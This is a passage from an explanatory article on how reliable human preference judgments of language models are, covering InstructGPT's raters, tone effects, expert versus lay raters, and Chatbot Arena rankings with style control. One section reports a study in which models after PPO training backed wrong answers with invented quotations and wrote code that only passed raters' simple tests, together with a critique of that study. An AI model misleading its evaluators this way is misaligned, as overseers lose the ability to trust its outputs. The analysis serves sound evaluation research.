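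About one vote in six would go against the majority view. If the majority preferred a model's output in 75% of pairs, individual votes would give it a win rate of about 67%. Random noise like this pulls a win rate toward 50% but can't move it past 50%, and it largely averages out over thousands of votes.

Some of the noise comes from raters who change their minds. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people judged 75 pairs of chatbot answers twice and preferred the same answer both times in only 68% of them. The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. With 75 pairs, the 68% figure has a margin of error of about 11 points, but it suggests that 73% agreement between two different people is respectable.

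### What the instructions asked for

Ouyang's team told raters to put helpfulness to the user first while it was collecting training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first on most tasks in the final evaluation. A much more helpful output could still win despite a slight lapse in either, unless the subject was high-stakes, such as medicine or law. For borderline cases, the team told raters to ask themselves which output they would "rather receive from a customer assistant" trying to help with the task.

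That question favors a model that behaves like an assistant. It is a fair standard for a company whose customers want an assistant, but a weak measure of which model has more ability. The change of priorities counts in InstructGPT's favor, because its models won under a stricter standard than the one their training data reflected.

But raters could apply the stricter standard only to falsehoods they noticed. The form had eleven yes-or-no questions about each output, and the one about invented facts concerned tasks such as summaries, where the rater could compare the output with the supplied text. A false answer to a question like "Who built the Statue of Liberty?" could count against a model only through its overall score and rank. The team generally told raters to skip tasks that needed expertise they lacked. This avoided blind guesses but also removed some prompts on which a more knowledgeable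 model would have had an advantage.

Instructions to raters can also affect how the model behaves. The team had told raters to reward answers that admit uncertainty, and suspected that this taught the models to hedge too much. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, the 175B InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately, then listed several possibilities.

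### Raters who produced no training data

With so few contractors, the reward model might have learned their quirks, such as one person's fondness for numbered lists. The same people also judged the finished models, so InstructGPT could have scored higher for matching those quirks.

Ouyang's team checked this with a second group of raters from the same two companies, who had not taken the screening test or produced any training data. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original raters. The team also split the original raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by raters in the groups they were trained on, and 69.6% of those made by the group left out. The gap is under 3 points, which means most of what the reward models learned was common to the raters.

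This is good evidence against overfitting to individual raters, but it can't reveal errors that all the raters share. The second group came from the same labor market and had no better way to check an answer. They agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, more than the screened raters did, but raters also agree when they both miss an invented quotation. Collecting more votes doesn't correct such errors, because each vote repeats the same mistake.

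### Models that imitated ChatGPT's style

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, found a shared error of this kind while testing a cheap way to copy ChatGPT. They fine-tuned base models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers, collected from conversations posted online and similar sources. The training was supervised imitation, without human comparisons or reinforcement learning, so the experiment is evidence about raters, not about RLHF.

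Seventy-one crowd workers compared the imitation models with ChatGPT on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. Three people rated each pair, and the majority decided. They judged about 70% of the best imitation model's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. That figure includes ties, so it isn't a win rate. The researchers were at first surprised by how good the models seemed.

Results differed on tests with known answers. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the 13B base model scored 20 before imitation training and 15 after it, while ChatGPT scored 31. Scoring requires an exact match with a short reference answer, so a chattier style may explain part of the drop, but it doesn't easily explain the gap with ChatGPT, which is also chatty.

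The models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the LLaMA base model did so 13% of the time, and the model trained on the most imitation data did so 81% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, ChatGPT and the imitation model both explained how two machine learning algorithms differ. Both gave an overview, a list and a closing summary, but ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct and the imitation model's was completely wrong.

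Gudibande and colleagues had removed prompts about code because crowd workers couldn't review them reliably. The raters therefore missed these weaknesses on prompts that the researchers thought they could judge. GPT-4 showed the same pattern as a judge, so replacing people with a language model would not have solved the problem.

### The effect of confident wording

To isolate the effect of tone, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had the same models answer the same requests in different styles. They gave the models hidden instructions to respond authoritatively, or cautiously and uncertainly, or in simple or complex language. One group of crowd workers scored the 1,500 outputs for quality, and another marked specific errors. The researchers also marked 300 examples for each type of error themselves, to estimate its true rate.

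The crowd workers missed many factual errors, especially when the wording was assertive. They also thought cautious answers contained more errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer, partly because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers knew what they were testing, so their marks are not a neutral standard.

Quality scores correlated with perceived assertiveness (0.68). Sounding assertive may have raised the scores, but good answers may also sound more assertive.

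In a separate experiment on 900 outputs, Hosking and colleagues measured how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most. Factual errors and misstatements of what the request said lowered it much less. Raters also agreed less often about factual errors than about refusals, because checking a claim takes more work than spotting a refusal.

The researchers slipped in some answers that belonged to a different request. Raters rightly called these irrelevant, but they also marked more factual errors in them, even though being off topic doesn't make a statement false. A bad first impression seems to have affected how they answered the other questions. If that happens in a comparison with GPT-3, raters may mark an output that ignores the request for faults it doesn't have.

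Only part of this study concerned feedback-trained models. One model in the tone experiment, the 13B chat version of Llama 2, had gone through RLHF. For a given quality score, it sounded more assertive than the others, including Cohere's 52B Command model. Cohere had also fine-tuned Command on preference scores, but without RLHF. The researchers called the comparison preliminary because the two models also had different pretraining.

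### Raters with three minutes, or ten

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people judge outputs from the same 7B models before and after feedback training with PPO. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote code to solve a programming problem. Both tasks had known correct answers, so the researchers could count how often people's judgments were wrong.

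They recruited 35 experienced readers through Upwork and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering. The readers had three minutes per question and the programmers ten, and both groups earned more for correct decisions. The programmers could write tests and run the code. For the reading task, the team tried two reward models, one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and one on people's judgments of arguments in this task. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, which roughly imitated how people in a pilot study had checked programs.

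| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Raters' errors, before and after PPO | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval, the share of outputs that raters considered correct, rose in all three cases, while the share that was actually correct barely changed. The raters weren't getting careless, since readers used their full three minutes both times and programmers spent slightly longer on the PPO model's outputs.

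After PPO, the reading model backed wrong answers with more convincing invented quotations and statistics. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed the few tests people thought to try. In one example, the rater accepted its program, which passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, and rejected the earlier model's, which passed 58.3%.

The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take a typical reader about 15 minutes to read. Raters had three minutes, so they could only search for supporting text, and even before PPO they did little better than chance.

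Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the training. The code cut each passage to its first few hundred tokens, and in 86% to 88% of cases what remained wasn't enough to answer the question. The reward model received none of the passage. Neither model could learn anything about correctness, so training could only improve persuasion. They reran the version with arena votes, using a newer model that received the full passage, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They didn't rerun the other two versions or repeat the human study.

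The original researchers defended the design in a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, the forum version of the critique. They said they had withheld the passage from the reward model to mimic people who lack the time to check a long document, and that popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs.

The critique greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. InstructGPT's reward model, by contrast, read each prompt along with the output, and the team dropped prompts of more than 1,000 tokens instead of cutting them short. But the critique leaves the findings about people mostly intact. Human raters with money at stake accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers from a model that argued well.

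### How missed errors can decide a comparison

Suppose a small model wins a share $s$ of votes when raters notice no errors. In a share $e$ of pairs, only the small model's answer contains a factual error. Raters catch a share $c$ of those errors and then always choose the other model. The small model's win rate is

$$W = s\,(1 - e\,c)$$

With the invented values $s = 0.6$ and $e = 0.3$, the small model wins 42% of the time if raters catch every error, so it loses overall. If they catch 35%, about the rate for one of the reading models after PPO, it wins 54%. The small model loses overall once raters catch more than about 56% of the errors.

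This matters more when comparing the 1.3B model with the prompted or supervised 175B models than with plain GPT-3, which often failed in obvious ways. The prompted and supervised models' answers usually looked competent, so accuracy could have been one of the few differences between two presentable answers, and it was the hardest for raters to see.

### Experts and lay raters since 2024

The obvious remedy is to hire experts, and several recent studies compare their judgments with those of non-experts. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) notes that changing the quality of raters can lead to very different conclusions, and that existing reward models often outperform non-experts.

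The clearest reversals are in creative writing. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) had 28 readers with graduate training in writing and 516 other college-educated readers compare excerpts by people and by AI. When the researchers had only prompted the AI, the trained readers favored the human writing by odds of nearly 8 to 1, while the general readers favored the AI writing by 1.8 to 1. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the trained readers agreed with each other at 0.41 and the general readers at 0.08. The researchers had expected low agreement among the general readers because such readers' tastes vary.

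*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports the same kind of split, with experts choosing human writing 82.7% of the time and lay judges 44.0%. Lay judges tended to praise text that flowed well and was easy to follow. When the AI had been fine-tuned on high-quality books, though, experts chose its writing 62.2% of the time and lay judges 68.9%, so the experts weren't simply hostile to AI. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) also found that a group of mostly lay readers gave weight to readability and rich vocabulary. In fiction these are matters of taste, so a company that sells light stories to the public should probably rely on lay judges.

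Other disagreements look more like mistakes. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) examined replies to people with troubles. In 48% of the conversations where experts found a reply dismissive, at least one crowd worker saw validation or understanding in it. No two experts disagreed in that way. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) found that non-experts considered low-accuracy AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as doctors' answers, and often said they would follow the advice.

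Expertise sometimes changes raters' preferences very little. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (2025), a beginner, an advanced evaluator and an expert compared 70 pairs of answers about drug treatment. All three preferred the physicians' answers to ChatGPT's at least 97% of the time. They agreed much less about which answers contained false information. The expert found some in 56% of ChatGPT's answers and the advanced evaluator in 33%. Raters can therefore agree almost completely on which answer is better while disagreeing about which answers contain errors, so a high agreement rate doesn't show that they checked the facts.

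Experts also don't always prefer other experts' answers. In *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses Across Geographic Regions* (2026), physicians at every level of experience ranked GPT-4's answers above those of verified physicians. The model's answers may have been better, or doctors too may respond to thorough, well-organized prose. We can't tell which from a ranking alone.

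### What raters are right to reward

Preference is still a meaningful measure. An answer is of little use if the reader can't follow it or if it addresses a different question, even when every sentence in it is true. Much of what InstructGPT's customers asked for has no single correct answer, so a reader's opinion is the natural test. The heavy penalty for refusals in the experiment by Hosking's team also makes sense, since the person asking got no answer.

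Patients value clarity and can judge whether they understood an explanation, but they need someone else to check whether it was true. In *Patients prefer ChatGPT to institutional websites for questions on radiation-based imaging exams* (2026), patients in several countries rated ChatGPT's explanations 0.7 points higher on a 7-point scale than text from hospitals and similar institutions. Clarity was the main theme of their comments, and some found the websites too superficial. A 2026 review, *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, concluded that AI help tends to make medical communication clearer, provided the information is accurate.

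### Protocols that make errors visible

An evaluator can have the intended users choose the answer they would rather receive, and have people who know the subject look for errors. These should be different people, because someone's overall impression of an answer can affect how they mark its errors. The error checkers should also have to point to the false sentence and say what is wrong with it. The MultiPref dataset, which *ResponseRank* (2025) describes, partly follows this approach. Each pair of answers has four judgments from workers with different levels of expertise, who gave separate preferences for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, along with their reasons.

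Checkers need sources and enough time to use them. The 2020 summarization raters had an easier job because each post was short and contained everything they needed to check its summary. For open questions, a search tool can provide the necessary information. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) gave AI judges a fact-checking tool and found that they matched the correct verdicts on long factual answers more often than they did without it, and more often than human raters did. Even without the tool, a more elaborate prompt raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 63% to 78%. Among other instructions, the prompt had the model write its own answer before comparing the two it was judging. Human raters could do the same to notice what an answer omits or contradicts before its style influences them.

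Having several raters judge each pair, and repeating some pairs later, would let readers separate noise from real differences of opinion. Giving raters a "slightly better" option is also useful, because those votes are the least stable.

To find out what raters miss, the evaluator can take some correct answers, change one fact in each, and write both a confident and a cautious version. The share of these planted errors that raters catch estimates $c$ in the formula above, and the difference in catch rate between the two versions measures how much tone misleads them. A few hundred such answers, mixed in with the real ones, would be enough to estimate the catch rate to within about 5 percentage points.

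## Reading the rank of a small chat model in a public arena

InstructGPT's raters had to guess what a customer wanted. In a public arena, the people who judge the answers also wrote the prompts, so they know what they wanted. But nobody trains them, gives them instructions or makes them check facts before voting. The best-known arena, Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), opened in April 2023.

### From a vote to a rank

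After seeing the two anonymous answers, a visitor can vote immediately or continue the conversation first. The vote can go to one model, to a tie, or to "both are bad", and the models' names appear only afterward. By January 2024, LMSYS had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people on 50 models. It expected most voters to be researchers and hobbyists eager to try new models.

The site collects more votes on pairs of models whose result is still uncertain, then weights the votes to correct for this. The Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into scores with margins of error. Under the system LMSYS described in 2024, a model's rank was 1 plus the number of models whose whole margin of error lay above its own, so several models could share a rank. Arena now gives every model a separate rank. On November 22, 2026, two models that both scored 1512 ranked third and fourth.

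To check the quality of the votes, LMSYS had graduate students at Berkeley judge 160 randomly chosen battles between GPT-4 Turbo and two weaker models. The students didn't know which model wrote which answer. They spent three to five minutes on each battle and looked up facts with a search engine.

| GPT-4 Turbo's opponent | Voters' agreement with each expert | Experts' agreement with each other | GPT-4 Turbo's win rate, voters | GPT-4 Turbo's win rate, experts |
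|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B chat | 72.8%, 77.8% | 89.8% | 81.2% | 89.4%, 86.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.8%, 83.1% | 79.4% | 76.3% | 82.5%, 89.4% |

LMSYS considered the votes decent, and attributed most of the gap between voters and experts to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. The 81.2% win rate from voters corresponds to a lead of 254 points over Llama 2 13B, while the win rates from experts correspond to leads of 329 and 370. In this sample, voters placed the weaker model 75 to 115 points closer to the stronger one than experts who checked the facts did. That difference is far larger than the lead of any small model in the next few cases.

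### Starling, Gemma 2 and GPT-4o mini

In December 2023, LMSYS scored Starling 7B at 1083 and Llama 2 70B chat at 1069, but Starling had only 2,250 votes. Sampling error alone makes a score from that many votes uncertain by about 14 points either way, so Starling's 14-point lead could easily be chance. Zephyr, another 7B model often mentioned alongside Starling, scored 1045, which implies that it would beat the Llama model 47% of the time.

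Two more 7B models, OpenChat 3.5 (1077) and OpenHermes 2.5 (1075), also scored above Llama 2 70B. Starling's developers trained OpenChat 3.5 further on GPT-4's rankings of answers, which added 6 points, equivalent to a 51% win rate against OpenChat 3.5. OpenHermes had only supervised fine-tuning. All four small models were built on Mistral 7B, a newer base model than Llama 2. A better base model and good fine-tuning data therefore explain these results at least as well as feedback does. In November 2026, Starling ranks 379th, below OpenHermes (374th) and OpenChat 3.5 (368th).

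*Smaller, Safer, More Transparent* (Nanda, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) reports that Google's Gemma 2 2B scored above every version of GPT-3.5 in the arena at its release on July 31, 2024. Its score had a margin of error of 10 points. OpenAI has never published the size of GPT-3.5 Turbo, so nobody outside the company can say how much larger it is than Gemma. The comparison with Llama 2 70B chat is clearer because that model is nominally 35 times the size of Gemma 2 2B. In November 2026, the Gemma model ranks 358th and the Llama model ranks 378th.

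Google trained Gemma 2 2B by distillation, which means training a small model to reproduce what a larger one would write, often including the probabilities the larger model gives to each possible next token. A distilled model therefore gets part of its ability from the larger model's training.

Gemma 2 9B SimPO comes closest to a controlled test of preference training. SimPO is a method related to DPO that scores an answer by its average log probability per token, which reduces the incentive to write at length. In November 2026 the SimPO model ranks ten places above the Google chat model it started from. Between the two are Nemotron-4 340B, an NVIDIA model 38 times as large, and Llama 3 70B. The additional training therefore moved the 9B model past both larger models, but the gain was small. In an undated Arena list from 2026, the SimPO model has 1280 points and Mistral's 24B Small, which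 ranks five places lower in November, has 1274. At that spacing, ten places are about 12 points, or a 52% win rate against the original model.

OpenAI released GPT-4o mini in July 2024 as a cheaper alternative to GPT-4o. By late August it shared sixth place with Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two others, while Claude 3 Opus was 16th, according to LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). A shared rank implies a win rate close to 50% between the models. The sizes of most of these models, including GPT-4o mini, are secret, but GPT-4o mini's name and price suggest that it has far fewer than 405 billion parameters.

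### One generation of Gemma against seven times the size

Google has released small chat models since February 2024, and most are still on the leaderboard. In May 2026, AITNT News (2026) published a copy of the arena's scores for English prompts, which makes it possible to compare size with age within one family:

| Generation | Smallest model | Middle model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 (February 2024) | 2B: 1118 | 7B: 1167 | |
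| Gemma 2 (June and July 2024) | 2B: 1221 | 9B: 1277 | 27B: 1298 |
| Gemma 3 (March 2025) | 4B: 1308 | 12B: 1349 | 27B: 1374 |
| Gemma 4 (April 2026) | | | 31B: 1461 |

Scores rise with model size across each row, and rise more with newer generations down each column. Gemma 3 27B scored 76 points higher than Gemma 2 27B, which is the same size, and 66 points higher than Gemma 3 4B. About nine months of progress therefore raised the score slightly more than a nearly sevenfold increase in size.

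Some arena results look like InstructGPT's. Gemma 3 4B leads Gemma 2 27B by 10 points, which implies a win rate of 51.4%, but their margins of error (12 and 4 points, respectively) overlap, so they are best described as level. Gemma 2 2B leads the original Gemma 7B by 54 points, which implies a win rate of 58%. However, all of these are chat models that Google trained to answer requests, and several things besides the feedback changed between generations.

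Small open models have kept rising. In November 2026, Gemma 4 31B ranks 84th of 427, and the July 2025 version of Alibaba's Qwen3 30B ranks 198th. Molmo 2, an 8B model, is 271st, three places above Llama 3.3 70B. IBM's 3B Granite 4.2 is 305th, two places above the original GPT-4 of March 2023. But these small models are still well behind the best ones. Granite 4.1 8B has a score of 1305 and the leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, has 1527, so the Google model should win 78% of the time.

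### Age, rising standards and the opponent's own feedback

GPT-3 had no feedback training, so Ouyang's comparison could show what feedback and demonstrations add to a model. In the arena cases, nearly all the larger models had been through feedback training, including Llama 2 70B chat, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 405B. If a small model beats one of them, its developers may have used feedback better, but they may also have had better pretraining data, used distillation or started later.

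The later start matters a great deal. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, estimate that the average model in the arena's battles of August 2024 would score about 78% against the average model of May 2023. That is a gain of roughly 220 rating points in 15 months, or 15 a month. Starling's lead over Llama 2 70B equals about one month of this progress, and Llama 2 70B is about four months older. The average also depends on which models the site chose to serve, so it doesn't measure progress at a fixed size, but the Gemma scores suggest a rate of the same order.

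A newer model could also gain if voters had become harder to please and judged the older one more harshly as a result. Chen and colleagues tested a closely related possibility on 1.26 million votes between models that never changed. Voters did become stricter. Among 14 pairs with many votes in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. But among the 2024 votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend. Old votes can therefore still be used to decide which of two models people prefer, but they can no longer be used to tell whether people would find either answer good enough.

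The company hosting a model can also replace it without changing its name. In December 2023, LMSYS's scores for the March and June versions of GPT-4 were 49 points apart, which implies a 57% win rate for the higher-scoring version. A claim that a small model "beats GPT-4" therefore needs to give the version date of both models.

### Style control as a regression

Stiennon's team estimated the effect of summary length by adding a term for length to the formula that predicts raters' choices. LMSYS did the same for arena votes in August 2024 and called it style control. For a battle between models $A$ and $B$,

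$$\log\frac{P(A \text{ wins})}{P(B \text{ wins})} = \beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_{k=1}^{4}\gamma_k z_k, \qquad z_k \propto \frac{f_{A,k} - f_{B,k}}{f_{A,k} + f_{B,k}}$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the models' strengths. The four features $f_k$ are an answer's length in tokens and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative, so a 20-token gap counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. The regression also estimates the four coefficients $\gamma_k$, but the leaderboard ranks models by their strengths alone, as if every pair of answers matched in style.

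Length had by far the largest coefficient, 0.249, followed by lists (0.031), headers (0.024) and bold text (0.019). LMSYS rescaled the features to make these numbers comparable. If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than the other wins 56% of the time when the models are equally strong. That is equivalent to a 43-point lead in the arena, about three times Starling's lead over Llama 2.

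The adjustment moved several models whose names suggest a smaller size down the list, and some larger ones up:

| Model | All prompts, before and after | Hard prompts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |

GPT-4o mini dropped to 8th when LMSYS adjusted only for length and to 11th when it adjusted only for formatting, so lists, headers and bold text had helped the model more than wordiness. After LMSYS adjusted for both, Claude 3 Opus moved from ten places behind GPT-4o mini to one place ahead.

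LMSYS warned that this is an observational analysis. Working through a problem step by step makes an answer longer and more accurate, so the regression may treat some real quality as style. It can also miss features that nobody has listed. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues) later added the number of emojis and the emotional tone of an answer to the regression.

Style still predicts votes. In *Chatbot Arena analysis*, Liu (2026) used style features alone to predict the winners of about 98,000 battles and got an AUC of 0.656, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Better models may also format their answers better, so this result doesn't show that style caused all the votes it predicted.

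Style control now seems to be the standard setting for ordinary text chat. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the company went back to plain Bradley-Terry scores for its search leaderboard in August 2025 because style has different effects there. On the current text leaderboard, several of the small models' early successes have disappeared:

| Small model and opponent | Early result, no style control | Ranks in November 2026 |
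|---|---|---|
| Starling 7B and Llama 2 70B chat | Starling 14 points ahead | 379 and 378 |
| Gemma 2 2B and GPT-3.5 Turbo | Gemma ahead of every version | 358, and 346 and 356 for two versions |
| GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 405B | Level in 6th place | 277 and 252 |
| GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Opus | 6th and 16th | 277 and 268 |

Changes other than style control may also have lowered GPT-4o mini's rank. Arena has collected more votes, removed suspicious voters and, since July 2025, given more weight to models with few battles. In May 2026 it began counting votes from some conversations that visitors had started with a single model. But the August 2024 analysis changed only the adjustment for style, and GPT-4o mini's rank fell there too.

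### Private tests and the Llama 4 version

Adjusting for style cannot correct for scores that developers never publish. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analyzed about 2 million battles and 243 models. They found that a few large companies had tested many unreleased versions of their models in the arena and could choose which result to make public. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

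Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good, because some will have been lucky. The two sides disagree about how much. In a simulation by Singh's team, choosing the best of 20 versions gave a gain of about 100 points. *Feedback on Figure 7* points out that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen, and that this width determined the answer. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the gain from luck at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and notes that it shrinks to zero as new votes arrive.

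LMArena's argument about luck is more convincing, since its estimate follows from the actual size of the sampling error. Even so, 11 points is most of Starling's lead over Llama 2. The versions may also really differ, in which case a developer who tries 27 and keeps the one that arena visitors like best gets a lasting increase in score. The Decoder reported that LMArena's operators called such optimization for people's preferences "a positive thing". That is true for a developer whose customers resemble arena visitors, but the optimization is a problem for anyone who treats the score as a measure of general ability.

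Singh and colleagues also found that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all arena data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. When they raised the share of arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that this result doesn't apply directly to human votes, because ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and a language model as judge. It also disputed the claim that open models had only 8.8% of the data, and gave 40.9% as the right figure. Much of that dispute is about definitions, since Singh's 8.9% covers only fully open-source models, and adding the open-weight ones brings the total to 38.6%.

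For old small models, it matters more that the site had stopped serving 205 of the 243 models, though it officially listed only 47 as retired. A model the site no longer serves gets no new votes, so its rank depends on old contests and on chains of shared opponents. Starling and Llama 2 are both old models.

Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of Singh's coauthors work at Cohere, which has entered its own models, and they began the study after noticing that one of those models appeared less often than its rivals. LMArena said that any developer may test as many versions as it has room for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine. Singh's team wanted LMArena to limit private versions, for example to three at a time, and to publish every score permanently. LMArena did neither, but since September 2025 it has marked the score of a model that it tested anonymously as "preliminary"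 until the model gets enough votes after its public release.

Llama 4 shows how much a special version can gain. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place, which puzzled users because they didn't find it that good. Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality", according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a news report. The arena's operators responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the model's battles and adding the public version to the leaderboard. They said Meta should have made clear that it had customized the model for human preference (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later said in an interview that the released model had no such tuning and so ranked "further down" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

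In November 2026 the public version of Maverick ranks 260th, 49 places below Gemma 3 27B, which came out a month earlier and has about a fifteenth as many total parameters. That pair alone doesn't show that size hardly matters, since the two versions of Maverick suggest that tuning for arena voters can outweigh such differences in size. Meta hasn't published enough about the tuning to show exactly what it changed.

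### A worked reading: Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek V3.2

Google wrote in its April 2026 announcement, *Gemma 4*, that the model family "outcompetes models 20x its size" in the arena. DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, is about 22 times the size of Gemma 4 31B. A reader can work out what Google's claim means in six steps.

1. Convert the gap to a win rate. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* gives 1451 points for the Gemma model and 1425 for DeepSeek V3.2. A lead of 26 points implies that voters would prefer Gemma 54% of the time.

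2. Allow for the margin of error. LMLearning's *Text Generation Arena 文本生成模型排行榜*, a copy of the leaderboard, lists Gemma 4 31B with a margin of 8 points on 5,855 votes. If DeepSeek's margin is as wide, the win rate is probably between 52% and 55%. The lead is small but unlikely to be luck. Ranks are much less exact. The May 2026 list for English prompts gave Gemma 4 31B a possible range from 15th to 61st.

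3. Compare the computing as well as the parameters. DeepSeek V3.2 uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for any one token, while Gemma 4 31B uses all of its own. By that measure the larger model is 1.2 times the size of the smaller one, not 22 times. Google's score is also for a version that reasons at length before it answers, which costs more computing. DeepSeek's reasoning version doesn't do better in the arena than its ordinary one, and ranks 135th against 131st.

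4. Check the dates. DeepSeek V3.2 joined the leaderboard in December 2025 and Gemma 4 in April 2026, so Gemma had a four-month advantage. To see whether age explains the result, look for a large model that is newer. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 550 billion parameters, of which it uses 55 billion per token, arrived in June 2026 and ranks 124th, against 84th for Gemma. Age alone is therefore not enough to explain Gemma's place.

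5. Find out how the developers trained both models. DeepSeek V3.2 is itself a feedback-trained chat model. Google says that it built Gemma 4 from the same research and technology as Gemini 3, its far more capable commercial model. The comparison can't separate the effect of feedback from whatever Gemma gained from that work.

6. Look at what happened after the release. By November 2026 voters had had more than seven months with the public model, and it still ranked 47 places above DeepSeek V3.2, apparently with style control on. That makes lucky selection before release an unlikely explanation. The remaining check is the ranking for the kind of prompt the reader cares about, since the overall order can change from one category to another.

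After these checks, Google's claim still holds for arena voters, who slightly prefer the smaller model. That preference is a good reason to try Gemma 4 31B for everyday chat, but very weak evidence that human feedback can make up for a twentyfold difference in size.

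## Checking the preference against correct answers

A vote for Gemma 4 31B over DeepSeek V3.2 shows which answer a visitor preferred, but not whether that answer was correct. Tests with known answers can measure correctness. Ouyang and colleagues ran such tests on the same InstructGPT and GPT-3 models that their raters compared, so readers can compare the raters' preference for the small model with its test scores.

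### The 1.3B InstructGPT and GPT-3 on public tests

The table shows five of the tests and adds a third model, the 1.3B GPT-3 from which the team trained the small InstructGPT. Zero-shot prompts contain only the task, while few-shot prompts also include worked examples. F1 measures how closely the words of an answer match a reference answer, and BLEU measures how closely the short phrases in a translation match a reference translation. Higher scores are better in every row.

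| Test | What the model has to do | 1.3B InstructGPT | 175B GPT-3 | 1.3B GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, zero-shot (accuracy) | Pick the sensible continuation of a paragraph from four options | 0.552 | 0.781 | 0.549 |
| SQuADv2, few-shot (F1) | Answer a question from a passage, or recognize that the answer isn't there | 58.3 | 69.8 | 58.9 |
| DROP, few-shot (F1) | Answer a question by counting, sorting or calculating with facts from a passage | 23.9 | 35.3 | 25.4 |
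| French to English, few-shot (BLEU) | Translate a sentence | 27.7 | 39.9 | 31.4 |
| TruthfulQA, question-answer prompt (share true and informative) | Answer a question that invites a popular misconception | 0.285 | 0.251 | 0.193 |

GPT-3 is clearly better in the first four rows. On HellaSwag, where guessing would be wrong 75% of the time, the small InstructGPT chose the wrong continuation 45% of the time, compared with 22% for GPT-3.

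The full results include both zero-shot and few-shot scores for eight tests. GPT-3 beat the 1.3B InstructGPT on all 16 scores, and even the 6B GPT-3, which also had no feedback training, beat it on 14.

The small model scored 3.4 points higher on TruthfulQA, but a lead that size on 817 questions could be chance. GPT-3 was also at a disadvantage, because the question writers chose some of the questions because it had answered them wrongly. The scores in the table come from an automatic grader. When people judged the answers, they rated most of the PPO models above GPT-3, but they rated the 1.3B InstructGPT slightly below the GPT-3 of the same size.

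Raters could still prefer the small model because these tests don't expose GPT-3's main weakness. Worked examples show a base model what the task is, and on multiple-choice tests the model doesn't have to write an answer, because the team checked which option it gave the highest probability. A model that would respond to a customer's question with more questions can still do well on these tests.

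In the SST test, a model labels snippets of film reviews as positive or negative. Without worked examples, the 1.3B GPT-3 was right 59% of the time and the 1.3B InstructGPT 81%. With examples, both were right about 84% of the time. On this task, a few examples improved GPT-3's accuracy about as much as InstructGPT's training did.

### What the small model gained and lost in training

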